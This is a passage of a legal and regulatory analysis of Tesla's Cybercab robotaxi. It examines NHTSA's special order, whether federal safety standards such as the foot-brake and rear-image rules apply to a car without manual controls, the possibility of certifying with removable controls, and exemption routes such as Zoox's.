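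Tesla's reading of the rules may not be secret. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, reported that Tesla insists the car is exempt from federal rules on manual controls. Tesla had no exemption, so the word is loose and most naturally describes the argument that those rules do not apply to the car. If the report reflects something Tesla had told outsiders, the company could not truthfully certify that this part of its reasoning had never been disclosed, though it could still claim confidentiality for the details.

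Other parts of the answer are not secret. In Request 1, NHTSA asked for a photograph of the certification label, which passengers can read on the door pillar of every Cybercab, and for the car's automation level, which Tesla had published in its emergency guide. NHTSA also asked whether the car has mirrors. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so a confidentiality claim over the entire file should be hard to sustain if anyone challenges it.

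The answer matters to riders because they cannot brake the car themselves, and to buyers because a finding of noncompliance could lead to a recall. Both groups would have had more information if Tesla had sought an exemption, as Zoox did, because Zoox had to make its case in an application that NHTSA published. Tesla instead certified the car itself and then claimed confidentiality, and has so far avoided a comparable public explanation.

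### What is known of the answer

The table separates what is public from what a complete response should contain. Its third column assumes Tesla obeyed the order, which only Tesla and the government can check.

| Part of the answer | What is known | What the order implies | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tesla had responded by November 6 | It responded by October 30, unless NHTSA allowed more time | The filing date, and whether Tesla sent anything by September 30 |
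| Oath | The order required one | A responsible officer signed an affidavit | Who signed, and whether with any reservations |
| Completeness | The public version withholds everything | Tesla addressed all 21 requests | Whether Tesla objected to any request or withheld documents |
| Applicable standards | Tesla had earlier told NHTSA that the cars met "all applicable" standards | The answer lists those standards and explains how Tesla chose them | Which standards are on the list |
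| Inapplicable standards | Press coverage attributes such an argument to Tesla | The answer gives Tesla's full reasons, or states that it makes no such claim | Which standards are involved, and whether the certification depends on the argument |
| Temporary controls | Tesla built test variants with a steering wheel and pedals | The answer states whether removable controls were part of the basis for certification | Whether they were, and for which standards |
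| Evidence of compliance | Tesla has published none of the evidence it gave NHTSA | The answer gives a method for each applicable standard, and any contrary results | The results, and whether the analysis predates the first label |

Even NHTSA may not have everything Tesla wrote about the standards. Its 2021 Special Order let Tesla withhold legally privileged documents, which would include much of its lawyers' advice, if Tesla listed each one and gave the basis for withholding it. If the Cybercab order has the same instruction, Tesla had to state its legal contentions but could withhold privileged internal memos about them, including any that warned against the inapplicability argument.

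The headline of Rivers's article says Tesla swore that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. This is an inference, because the file is sealed. It is reasonable to suppose that Tesla repeated under oath the claim of compliance NHTSA recorded in September. But in the affidavit NHTSA prescribed, Tesla swears only that its answers are complete and correct, not that the car meets the standards. A complete and correct answer could be that Tesla believes the foot-brake rule does not apply to the Cybercab.

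## The argument that some standards do not apply to a driverless car

Tesla's sworn reasoning is sealed, so the public does not know whether the company told NHTSA that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Outsiders can only reconstruct that argument from the agency's questions, remarks by Tesla executives and a very similar argument that Google made to NHTSA in 2015. In request 10, NHTSA described the idea behind the argument, that the drafters of some standards had only human drivers in mind. Lambert called this the core of Tesla's likely defence, but he inferred that from the question weeks before Tesla answered.

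### What Tesla executives have said

Before the launch, Tesla said that the Cybercab needed no special permission, but it did not say why. When someone on X asked Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, whether the limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year applied to the car, he replied "No." Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026) reported in April that Tesla had designed the car to comply with every existing standard, and that drone footage showed compliance labels on Cybercabs at the Austin factory. Moravy's answer is consistent with that explanation, but also with the view that some standards don't cover the car, because Tesla would not need an exemption in either case.

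Moravy returned to the subject on Tesla's July 22 earnings call. An analyst said NHTSA's administrator was already trying to get rid of the pedal, and asked whether Tesla needed "other things" at the federal level to increase Cybercab numbers. "The short answer is no," Moravy replied, according to the transcript, Tesla (2026). He may have meant that Tesla needed nothing at all, or nothing apart from the change to the pedal rule. If he meant the second, Tesla was counting on a change that NHTSA had not finished when the taxis began carrying passengers six weeks later.

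Moravy said of Tesla and NHTSA that "we're working together on it". Smart Cities Dive (2026) seems to have based its summary of the call on this remark, reporting him as saying that Tesla was working with regulators to meet the federal standards. That would mean the car did not yet meet them, but Moravy's own words are vaguer. He also praised the government's progress on rules for purpose-built driverless cars, which a company could welcome even if it believed the old rules did not apply to it.

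The closest thing to a public statement of this argument is still DaSilva's report that Tesla insists the car is exempt from the rules on manual controls. DaSilva paraphrases Tesla and does not identify a standard.

### The argument step by step

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A manufacturer has to certify a car only to the standards that apply to it.
2. Some provisions in those standards presuppose a human driver.
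3. A provision that presupposes a human driver does not bind a car that never has one.
4. The Cybercab meets every provision that remains, so its certificate is true.

The Safety Act supports the first step of the argument because it refers to "applicable" standards. Carmakers, for example, are not expected to certify to the rules for motorcycle brakes. But the manufacturer does not have the final say on which standards apply. NHTSA can disagree with Tesla, and a court can settle the matter. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, wrote that the contested question is whether self-certification covers a vehicle that lacks controls the standards specify.

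In its 2016 reply to Google, NHTSA accepted that many provisions were written on the assumption that a car has a human driver. Federal regulations defined "driver" as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system. Nobody riding in an ordinary Cybercab fits that definition.

The dispute is over how standards that assume a driver apply to a car without one. Suppose a building code from the days of lift attendants requires the attendant's stool to be bolted to the floor and every lift to have a hand lever that stops it. A modern lift with no attendant, stool or lever complies with the stool rule, because there is no stool to bolt down. It does not comply with the lever rule, because although the drafters probably expected an attendant to pull the lever, they required every lift to have one.

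The vehicle standards contain provisions of both kinds. FMVSS 208, for example, requires a warning for a seat belt "provided at the driver's seating position". If the car has no such position, it is at least plausible that this provision does not apply. FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the brakes without any such condition, and the sentence that requires it does not contain the word "driver".

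Tesla would have to be right about every provision it had treated as inapplicable, because the certificate covers the whole car. If even one of them did apply and the Cybercab did not meet it, the certificate would be untrue.

### Google's request and NHTSA's answer

In November 2015, Chris Urmson, the director of Google's self-driving project, wrote to NHTSA about a planned car without a steering wheel or pedals. Google argued that giving passengers these controls could be dangerous because passengers might override better decisions by the software. It asked the agency to interpret dozens of provisions and proposed three ways of doing so. NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless for this car and the provisions that mention a driver as inapplicable. Alternatively, it could treat the software as the driver, or treat the front left seat as the driver's position even if the person in it could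 not drive.

NHTSA (2016) treated the software as the driver. In a letter signed by its chief counsel at the time, Paul Hemmersbaugh, the agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Anthony Foxx, then the transportation secretary, called this reading significant but added, according to IndustryWeek, that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the standards.

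This reading is a problem for the inapplicability argument, because it means a driverless car does have a driver. A rule that the driver must be able to see a warning light would still apply to the car, and the manufacturer would have to show that the software receives the warning. Tesla could use this reading to claim that the Cybercab complies with such a rule, and might then not need to call the rule inapplicable. Its public position that the car already complies is consistent with both claims.

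Tesla could also challenge NHTSA's reading, because the definition the agency quoted describes the driver as an "occupant", and software does not occupy a seat. NHTSA acknowledged this problem by promising to consider rewriting the definition. A court that took the word literally might conclude that the Cybercab has no driver, and Tesla could then rely on Google's first proposal for any provision that depends on one.

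The agency went through Google's list provision by provision, and the results were mixed.

| Provision | What it requires | NHTSA's answer to Google |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 207, seats | A seat for the driver in every vehicle | Software does not need a seat |
| FMVSS 135, brake wear | A warning to the driver, or a way to check the linings by eye | Google should be able to certify using the visual check |
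| FMVSS 114, leaving park | The service brake is depressed before the car can shift out of park | The text does not demand a human foot, but NHTSA needed to know how the software applied the brake |
| FMVSS 208, belt warning | A warning system for the belt at the driver's seat | Perhaps unnecessary for such a car, but Google had not shown this |
| FMVSS 104, windshield wiping | A reference line through the centre of the driver's seat | Software has no seat, so Google could not certify to the text as written |
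| FMVSS 126, stability control | Tests that measure the angle of the steering wheel | Without a wheel, Google could not certify to these provisions |

Tesla's best precedent is NHTSA's decision on the driver's seat. The rule says, without any condition, that each vehicle "shall have" one, yet NHTSA concluded that a car driven by software could do without it. The wiper provision weakens Tesla's argument. It also referred to something the car did not have, but NHTSA decided that Google could not certify that its car complied. If such provisions automatically stopped applying when a car had no human driver, Google should have been free to ignore this one as well.

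Tesla could fairly reply that NHTSA never settled on a principle. The agency's best answer is that it followed the wording each time. A seat "for the driver" depends on who the driver is, so reinterpreting "driver" can change what the rule requires. That doesn't fully explain how the agency treated the wiper provision, which also depends on the driver, but it does explain why the agency held firm on equipment that the text requires no matter who is driving.

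NHTSA told Google several times that it could not accept a claim of compliance until it had a test to verify the claim. Those refusals are hard to reconcile with the agency's later notice on test procedures in the Federal Register (2020), which cites the Google letter. Tesla therefore has more room to claim compliance than Google had where a missing test was the only obstacle, but the notice does not weaken refusals that rested on the wording of a standard.

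### The turn signal

FMVSS 108 requires the steering wheel to cancel the turn signal. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel connects through a column to the steering rack, which turns the front wheels. Google explained in a follow-up letter that its software would cancel the signal according to the position of the rack. NHTSA agreed that it would have intended this if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the rule. It also agreed that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

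That was not enough, because the rule also requires a manual control. NHTSA said it understood Google's safety objection to letting passengers cancel a signal, but that it could not remove an express requirement through interpretation.

If the Cybercab cancels its signals in the way Google described, Tesla can cite NHTSA's own words to support its case on self-cancellation. For the manual control, Tesla would have to either argue that the requirement does not apply or fit a control. A cancel button on the touchscreen might be enough, since "manually operated" does not obviously exclude one. This part of FMVSS 108 is therefore a smaller obstacle than one might expect for a car without a steering wheel, although Tesla would have had to fit the control before it certified the car.

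### The foot brake

The inapplicability argument is weakest for the foot brake, largely because NHTSA has already rejected it when Google made it. Google asked the agency to treat the foot-control rule as inapplicable, arguing that its software would do all the braking and that a pedal would do nothing for safety. NHTSA was willing to call the software the driver, but wrote that this "does not excuse that vehicle from compliance" with the brake requirements. Google had also promised that the car would stop as well as FMVSS 135 requires. The agency replied that good stopping performance did not override the plain language of the rule, and suggested that Google apply for an exemption while NHTSA considered changing it.

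Tesla can correctly answer that the letter was limited to Google's facts and that NHTSA reserved the right to revise it, but Tesla would still need to point to a relevant difference between the two cars. Like Google's design, the everyday Cybercab has no pedal and relies on software for all its braking. Someone might be able to attach driver controls to a Cybercab, but that possible difference helps Tesla only if it relied on those controls, and it does not support the claim that the rule does not apply.

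A better reply is that the rule's purpose doesn't apply to a car with no steering wheel. NHTSA presumably required a foot control so that a driver could brake with both hands on the wheel. In a driverless car, a pedal might also tempt a passenger to interfere. Courts sometimes depart from the literal text of a rule to avoid an absurd result, but requiring a pedal in a robotaxi is not absurd, since Tesla was already running robotaxis with pedals in Austin. The rule may be a poor one for a car like the Cybercab, which is a reason to change it. In 2016 NHTSA wasn't sure the rule was a poor one even for such a car, and it suggested that Google reconsider its view that nobody would ever need the pedal.

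### The rear image

Of the three standards, FMVSS 111 gives Tesla its best chance. It defines the rear image as a visual image shown "to the vehicle operator". NHTSA agreed in 2016 that the software could be the operator and could therefore receive the information. Under that reading, a Cybercab whose rear camera feeds its driving system could comply without showing anything to the passengers.

But NHTSA declined to treat Google's car as compliant, because the agency had no way to establish that the software received as much information about the area behind the car as a human driver would. The published test procedure also measures how objects placed behind the car appear from the driver's eye position, and, as NHTSA observed of Google's self-driving system (SDS), "the eye position of the SDS does not exist".

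The 2020 notice weakens this objection but may not remove it. The requirement begins "When tested in accordance with the procedures", so the test partly defines what the image must show. Tesla could avoid much of the difficulty by also showing the image on the central screen, in front of both seats. The car would then have an image for people and a camera feed for the software, and Tesla would not have to claim that the rule does not apply.

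The mirror rules in the same standard are harder to argue around, because a camera is not a mirror, no matter who or what counts as the driver. NHTSA accepted that some of these provisions might be unnecessary for a car like Google's, but said that Google had not shown this. A manufacturer with better evidence could still bring it to NHTSA. There is no public sign that Tesla asked for an interpretation before it certified the Cybercab.

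### The standards name passenger cars

Each standard has a clause that lists the vehicles it covers. The clauses in FMVSS 108, 111 and 135 include passenger cars and make no exception for driverless ones.

Tesla could reply that such a clause settles only whether the standard covers the car, and that a provision within the standard may still regulate something the car lacks. Under the regulations, each standard applies "according to its terms", which gives this argument some support. A car with no driver's seating position might therefore fall under FMVSS 208 without needing a warning for the driver's belt.

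This reply works for conditional provisions but is weak for the foot brake. FMVSS 135 calls for a foot control, so applying the standard according to its terms means requiring one. To avoid that requirement, Tesla would have to read an unwritten exception into the standard, even though NHTSA has stated such exceptions explicitly elsewhere.

### The 2022 occupant protection rule

NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) amended the crash-protection standards for future vehicles without traditional manual controls. Among other changes, the rule excluded vehicles without steering controls from two standards that protect drivers from the steering column in a crash.

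Those two exclusions weaken Tesla's argument. A rule about the danger from a steering column could hardly apply to a car without one, so these provisions were the most likely to lapse without a rule change. NHTSA still used a public rulemaking to exclude such cars, which took two years from proposal to final rule. It made no comparable change to the standards on brakes, lamps or mirrors. A court could infer that NHTSA left those standards binding on driverless cars until it decided otherwise.

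Tesla can point to how NHTSA described the change. In the Federal Register abstract (2022), the agency wrote that the rule "clarifies existing terminology" and resolves ambiguities in applying the standards to vehicles without manual controls. The law firm Jones Day gave a similar account in *The Regulatory Fast Lane* (2022), noting that NHTSA had kept the existing text where it could. On this view, the agency was clarifying provisions that had never sensibly applied to driverless cars and had not yet reached the brake standard.

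That is a fair reading of some of the amendments. For example, it was unclear which seat was the "driver's" in a car that nobody drives, and a manufacturer needed to know this before deciding which crash protection to install there. There is no similar uncertainty about what a foot control is. The rule therefore supports Tesla's general claim that the old standards suit driverless cars poorly, but not the further claim that a manufacturer may disregard a clear requirement until NHTSA amends it.

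The rule also covered cars that people can drive in one mode and software in another. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, such a car must meet all applicable standards in both modes if its driving controls can be stowed. NHTSA evidently did not think that a car stopped being subject to the standards when its controls were stowed, although the word "applicable" leaves room to argue over individual provisions.

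### The proposal to delete the pedal requirement

NHTSA's 2026 proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars built only for automated driving raises the same issue more directly. Tesla again replies that the change would only clarify the law. Agencies do sometimes amend rules to end a dispute without conceding that the other side was right, so the proposal alone does not prove that the requirement applies to the Cybercab.

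NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google makes that reply hard to defend. The agency said it would have to change FMVSS 135 through rulemaking so that cars with no brake controls would "have a way to comply with the standard". It also said that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot make a substantive change to its clear language. NHTSA therefore treated this change as substantive a decade before proposing it.

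NHTSA's decision to exempt Zoox's robotaxi also suggests that the agency thinks these provisions bind driverless cars. However, the agency wrote in the decision that it has no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, said in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) that this would help Tesla to self-certify the Cybercab, because the quality of its camera-only driving would not be a central issue. Cathy Chase, who leads a highway safety group, objected that regulators seemed to favour mass deployment of driverless cars when "there's no evidence yet that they're safe".

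Grant is right that a car cannot break a driving-performance standard that doesn't exist. But his point does not apply to the provisions where the Cybercab is most vulnerable, because those concern equipment, and Zoox obtained an exemption because its vehicle lacked similar equipment. Chase worries about how safely the cars drive, which Grant's argument does not address.

### How far a court would defer to NHTSA

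If Tesla and NHTSA ended up in court, the judges would not automatically adopt the agency's reading of its standards. Courts used to defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations unless it was plainly wrong, a practice called *Auer* deference after a 1997 Supreme Court case. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept the practice but narrowed it. A judge must first try to work out a regulation's meaning from its text, structure, history and purpose, and may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous.

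Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment. A reading that the agency invented for the lawsuit would not qualify, nor would one that unfairly surprised the companies it regulates.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes but did not overrule *Kisor*. A court would therefore decide for itself what "applicable" and "reasonable care" mean in the Safety Act, but might still defer to NHTSA on an ambiguous term in a standard.

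A court could probably reach NHTSA's result on the foot brake without deferring to the agency, because "foot control" is not ambiguous in any way that helps Tesla. Tesla would have to show that the rule as a whole is ambiguous about driverless cars, and the clause covering passenger cars makes that difficult.

A court would have more reason to defer to NHTSA on the meaning of "operator" in the rear-image rule, but the agency's published reading partly favours Tesla. If NHTSA now insisted that the operator must be human, Tesla could object that the agency said the opposite in 2016 and that companies were entitled to plan on that basis. NHTSA could answer that it never accepted Google's car as compliant and had warned that its interpretations might change.

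Tesla might also have a defence even if NHTSA's reading is correct. In *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), a federal appeals court reversed an order for Chrysler to recall cars because NHTSA had not given the company fair notice of how it would test the cars' seat-belt anchorages. A manufacturer may therefore avoid a recall order if it could not have known what a standard required.

Tesla could plausibly argue that it lacked fair notice of how the rear-image requirement applied, because NHTSA's position in 2016 was unsettled and its 2020 notice changed part of the background. That defence is weak for the foot brake, because NHTSA told the maker of a car without pedals, in a letter that has been public for ten years, that its design would not comply with the rule "as written".

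The same letter bears on whether Tesla took reasonable care before it issued its certificates. A careful company preparing to certify a car without a brake pedal would have found the letter. Tesla may have read it and honestly concluded, perhaps on legal advice, that NHTSA was wrong. A court would have to decide, without deferring to NHTSA, whether Tesla then had "reason to know" that its certificates were false.

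## Certifying the car with controls that are later removed

Tesla could fit each Cybercab with a brake pedal, a steering wheel and mirrors, certify the car in that condition, and remove the equipment before the car carried passengers. The company would then not need to argue about whether the foot-brake rule applies. Nothing public shows that Tesla did this, but NHTSA evidently thought it possible.

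### Why NHTSA asked about removable controls

In its opening document, NHTSA says the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached" manual controls, and in requests 5 to 7 of the Special Order it asks about temporary ones. NHTSA had not used this language with Zoox. When it opened an audit query into Zoox's robotaxi in 2023, it repeated the company's description of a vehicle "lacking traditional driving controls". NHTSA's 2022 *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* has almost the same questions about the turn signal, mirrors and rear image as the Tesla order. For Tesla, the agency added a sentence to each question, asking whether the answer would differ if driver equipment were temporarily installed.

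NHTSA therefore probably had a specific reason to expect removable controls. Tesla may have mentioned them during its years of talks with the agency, or the agency's lawyers may have seen photographs of Cybercabs with steering wheels and anticipated the argument.

Request 5 asks whether a human can drive the car with temporary controls. If Tesla answered yes, that alone would not show that it used such controls to certify the car. Driverless cars sometimes get stuck, and someone has to move them. NHTSA (2025) allowed Zoox to demonstrate its robotaxi on public roads on the condition that field staff have a way to take control of a car and move it to a safe place. Tesla may have a plug-in controller for the same purpose and not have used it in certification.

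### Cybercabs with steering wheels

*Tesla put a steering wheel in a Cybercab* (Barontini, 2025) reported that a Cybercab with a steering wheel was seen in Texas in January 2025. A Reddit user separately photographed two of them driving in tandem in Austin. Electrek called the steering wheels "completely normal", because regulations generally require that a human safety driver be able to take over a prototype on public roads.

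Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, relayed two later sightings from social media. Its *Tesla Cybercab Spotted With Steering Wheel* (2026) describes photographs from March of what appear to be Cybercabs with steering wheels on or near a production line. Its *Cybercab Prototype Spotted With Steering Wheel and Pedals* (2026) describes a car at a charging station in May that had a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake pedal.

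Tesla began testing a version without these controls on Austin's streets in late June, with a safety monitor in the right-hand seat. InsideEVs' *Tesla Starts Testing Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab On Austin Streets* reported that the prototypes the site had previously seen in public had traditional controls. The Next Web's *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026) called the new test car a production version. Paid rides began about nine weeks after this testing started.

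The March photographs are the most suggestive evidence, because drone footage reported in April showed compliance labels on Cybercabs at the Austin factory. Together, they resemble what the public might have seen if Tesla had labelled cars with pedals attached and then removed the pedals for taxi service. But the photographs fit equally well with the test variants in Tesla's emergency guide. No public evidence shows that any one car had a steering wheel when Tesla labelled it and later carried passengers without one.

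### One brake pedal, from the test to the taxi ride

Suppose that Tesla did rely on a detachable pedal. The sequence might be:

1. Tesla attaches the pedal to a finished Cybercab and connects it to the brakes.
2. An engineer presses it at 100 km/h, and the car stops within the required 70 metres.
3. Tesla fixes the certification label to the door pillar.
4. A technician removes the pedal.
5. A passenger boards in Austin.

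The foot-control rule was in force throughout 2026. On July 31, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) still described dropping the pedal as a possible next step.

The braking test itself is unobjectionable. NHTSA's notice on test procedures (2020) distinguished equipment that a standard requires from equipment that is only used to run the test. Its example was FMVSS 126, which covers electronic stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The official test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel, but the standard does not require a steering wheel. A manufacturer may therefore test the car with "alternative ways of controlling the vehicle" and sell it without a steering wheel. A temporary steering wheel would be a reasonable way to control the car during the test. In its sworn answer to NHTSA, Zoox (2022) said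 it had evaluated three standards using its own procedures for applying the controls but had otherwise left NHTSA's test unchanged.

A brake pedal is different because it is also required equipment. The same notice says that a manufacturer may not certify a vehicle without one, and must seek an exemption unless NHTSA changes the rule. In the example, Tesla could discard the pedal after step 2 if it were only a tool for measuring stopping distance. Because the pedal is also the car's only foot control, after step 4 the car no longer has the foot control that the rule requires.

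Whether that breaks the law depends on when the car has to comply. Section 30112 refers to acts such as selling a new vehicle or introducing it into commerce, not to the day the car is tested or labeled. If the car first enters commerce when the passenger boards, it lacks a foot control when it has to comply, and the label does not change that.

Tesla could reply that the car entered commerce earlier, perhaps when it left the factory with its pedal attached. The Safety Act does not define when a car enters commerce if its manufacturer keeps it. On Tesla's view, the car complied when it had to, and section 30112 does not apply to what Tesla did with the pedal afterwards.

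NHTSA has taken a broader view of how long the duty to comply lasts. In a rule on adaptive equipment, it wrote that vehicles must continue to comply "until the time of their first retail sale". In a notice on occupant protection, it similarly described the standards as applying to new vehicles before their first sale for purposes other than resale. Tesla has not sold the taxis in its own fleet, so on a literal reading they must comply for as long as Tesla keeps them. But NHTSA was describing cars intended for sale, and a court might hesitate to apply its statements to a company's own fleet.

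NHTSA would probably examine the car in the form passengers use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that three NHTSA employees visited a Zoox site in Las Vegas in 2024 with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. They recorded apparent noncompliances with eight standards, including missing brake pedals and mirrors. If NHTSA inspected a Cybercab in service the same way, Tesla would have to explain why a pedal that had been removed should count toward compliance.

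### The ban on disabling safety equipment

Even if Tesla won the argument about timing, it would still face the make-inoperative prohibition in section 30122(b), which Congress added to the Safety Act in 1974. The text is in the U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative* (2023).

The prohibition covers manufacturers, including Tesla, as well as distributors, dealers, rental companies and businesses that repair motor vehicles for the public for pay. It does not cover private owners, and a business that bought Cybercabs to run as taxis would not obviously belong to any of the covered groups.

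The rule applies only if the company acts "knowingly". It would not cover a pedal that falls off in service, but Tesla would almost certainly be acting knowingly if it removed one by design.

The act does not define "make inoperative", though it allows the Secretary of Transportation to do so. In its rule on adaptive equipment, NHTSA treated removing, modifying or bypassing equipment as making it inoperative. Nobody in the car can brake with a detachable pedal while it is in a depot, though Tesla could rightly argue that the pedal itself still works and only needs reattaching.

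The prohibition protects equipment and design features that a company installed to meet an applicable standard, including their individual parts. Tesla could argue that a part it attaches only briefly is not "installed". That argument would be risky, because a pedal that was never installed could not have made the car compliant. NHTSA's order also refers to "temporarily installed" controls, so the agency evidently thinks temporary equipment can count as installed.

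An exception applies if the company reasonably believes that nobody will use the vehicle while the device is disabled, except for testing or a similar purpose during maintenance or repair. A technician may therefore take off a pedal to work on the brakes and drive the car around the yard to check them. The exception does not cover carrying paying passengers.

The Secretary may also exempt a person from the prohibition if this is consistent with motor vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit On-Off Switches for Air Bags* concerns one such exemption, in Part 595 of the federal regulations, which lets dealers and repair businesses fit airbag switches for people whose requests the agency has approved. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme for automated vehicles that it would have written partly into Part 595, according to a footnote in its letter to Zoox. This suggests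 the agency expected some companies to need permission before disabling required equipment on driverless cars.

### Whether the ban covers Tesla's own taxis

Tesla's best argument is that Congress wrote the make-inoperative prohibition for cars that customers already own. Older NHTSA interpretation letters give this some support. In one, NHTSA explained that the ban on selling noncomplying vehicles no longer applies after the first sale to a consumer, and then turned to the make-inoperative prohibition. In another, NHTSA told a company that it did not need to recertify vehicles it modified after their first purchase, but could not disable equipment that the standards required. Together, the letters suggest that the duty to build a complying car gives way to the duty not to undo its compliance at the first sale, which never happens if Tesla keeps the car.

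If the make-inoperative prohibition starts only at the first sale, the duty to comply presumably lasts until then, and a Cybercab without a pedal would violate section 30112 instead. This argument therefore helps Tesla only if neither section applies between a car's introduction into commerce and its first sale, leaving the manufacturer free to remove controls. NHTSA's letters do not mention such a gap, although the agency did not write them with a manufacturer's own taxis in mind.

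The wording of section 30122(b) also counts against Tesla, because it names manufacturers and does not mention a first sale. NHTSA apparently reads it this way too, since Tesla was running Cybercabs but not selling them when the agency asked it, in request 7, to reconcile any removal of controls with the prohibition.

The table shows how the answer changes with the moment of removal, assuming that the foot-brake rule applies.

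| When the pedal comes off | Duty to comply (section 30112) | Make-inoperative prohibition (section 30122(b)) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Tesla puts the car into commerce | The car does not comply when it must | Arguably applies too, but NHTSA would hardly need it |
| Afterwards, while Tesla still owns the car | Tesla says it has met the duty; on NHTSA's broader view, the duty continues | Applies on the plain text; Tesla can argue that it covers only sold cars |
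| After a sale, when Tesla or a repair shop removes it | Met, if the pedal was on the car at the sale | Applies |
| After a sale, when a private owner removes it | Met, if the pedal was on the car at the sale | Does not apply to the owner |

The scenario in the last row became less hypothetical in November 2026, when Tesla opened Cybercab sales to selected customers (AFP, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). But it would help Tesla only if the company delivered the cars with pedals attached, even though the Cybercab is designed to operate without them.

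Tesla can also point out that Congress meant the prohibition to stop businesses from disabling equipment that protects people. A pedal that no occupant is supposed to press protects nobody, and removing it might even make the ride safer. That is a sensible safety argument, but the prohibition does not require proof of harm. The statute leaves it to the Secretary to decide, through an exemption, whether disabling a device is consistent with safety.

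Tesla could cite FMVSS 206, the standard on door locks, as a precedent for removable equipment. It excludes doors designed for easy removal from vehicles built to operate without them, such as some off-road vehicles. NHTSA could answer that it wrote that exclusion into the standard and that the foot-brake rule has no equivalent. Without a written exclusion, Tesla's reasoning would let a carmaker install airbags, certify the car and then remove them. Tesla would no doubt reply that airbags protect passengers in a driverless car and pedals do not, but that reply is about which rules make sense for a driverless car, so it is close to the inapplicability argument.

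### How the two defences fit together

If the foot-brake rule applies to the Cybercab, Tesla needs a pedal to certify the car and may not remove it afterward. If the rule does not apply, Tesla may remove the pedal, because the prohibition on removing equipment covers only equipment that meets an "applicable" standard, but then it never needed the pedal to certify the car.

Relying on temporary controls could also weaken Tesla's argument that the rule does not apply, since a company that fits a pedal to certify a car is acting as though it does. Tesla could say it was being cautious because it knew NHTSA disagreed. In its later exemption request, Zoox noted NHTSA's position that driverless vehicles must have hand and foot controls.

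One way to reconcile the defences is to say that the Cybercab has a human driver, and meets the rules written for one, only while its controls are attached. On this reading, those rules stop applying once the controls are removed. This is at least coherent, but it relies on the inapplicability argument for every passenger trip, and the treatment of cars with stowable controls in NHTSA's 2022 rule on occupant protection weighs against it.

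In court, Tesla could argue first that the rule does not apply and then, if the judge disagreed, that the car had a pedal when Tesla certified it. Federal procedure allows alternative defences even if they are inconsistent. The second argument might help Tesla most against a charge of issuing a false certificate, since the label would have been literally true when Tesla attached it. But section 30115 also covers misleading certificates, and Tesla would have attached a permanent label while planning to remove the pedal that made it true.

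## Exemptions and rewritten standards as alternatives to self-certification

Tesla could have asked NHTSA for an exemption or waited for the agency to rewrite the rules, instead of claiming that the Cybercab met every existing standard. Zoox first tried self-certification, as Tesla later did, but ended up with an exemption.

### How an exemption works

Section 30113 of the U.S. Code authorizes exemptions, and Part 555 of the federal regulations sets out the procedure. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds on which a manufacturer may apply:

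- Meeting the standard would cause the company substantial economic hardship. Only companies that built fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year qualify, and they must have tried in good faith to comply.
- An exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- An exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without lowering its safety unreasonably.
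- The standard would keep off the market a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

Tesla is much too large for the hardship ground. The low-emission ground might be open to the Cybercab because the car is electric, and it allows some loss of safety. But that ground concerns development and field evaluation, which is a poor fit for a car that Tesla wants to mass-produce. Overall safety is the most natural ground for a robotaxi, and NHTSA approved Zoox's application on that ground.

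A company seeking an exemption based on overall safety must compare its vehicle in detail with one that meets the standards. It must submit any test results that show how far the vehicle falls short of a standard, and it can cite protection beyond what the law requires. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the Safety Act.

To help with the public-interest finding, NHTSA suggests that makers of driverless cars describe how the automated driving system performs. Its list includes the limits of the sensors, the shortest stopping distance from top speed, the number of cars per remote assistant, and any past incidents that caused deaths or injuries. A manufacturer that certifies its own car does not have to show NHTSA any of this first. Tesla's driving software was already under investigation for possible defects, so the company may have found this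 scrutiny nearly as unattractive as the production limit.

Exemptions last up to two years, or three in hardship cases. A company can build vehicles under the exemption only during that period, but the conditions apply to each vehicle for the rest of its life. To renew, a company repeats the application process, and if it applies at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. The agency can modify or end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that the company obtained with false or misleading information. Any interested person may ask it to do so.

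NHTSA has changed how it sets conditions on exemptions. It used to attach them rarely, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that this worked badly for driverless cars, whose software can improve greatly over a few years. The agency now puts one permanent condition in the exemption, subjecting the vehicles to continuing oversight, and sets the operating limits in a separate "operational authorization" that it can revise. The first authorization comes with the exemption, so the company can start work immediately.

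Manufacturers can also seek a special exemption under section 30114 for research, demonstrations and a few other purposes that don't include commercial service. NHTSA granted these for more than 460 imported automated vehicles from 2016 through 2025. Until April 2025, it did not offer them for vehicles built in the United States.

### The limit of 2,500 vehicles

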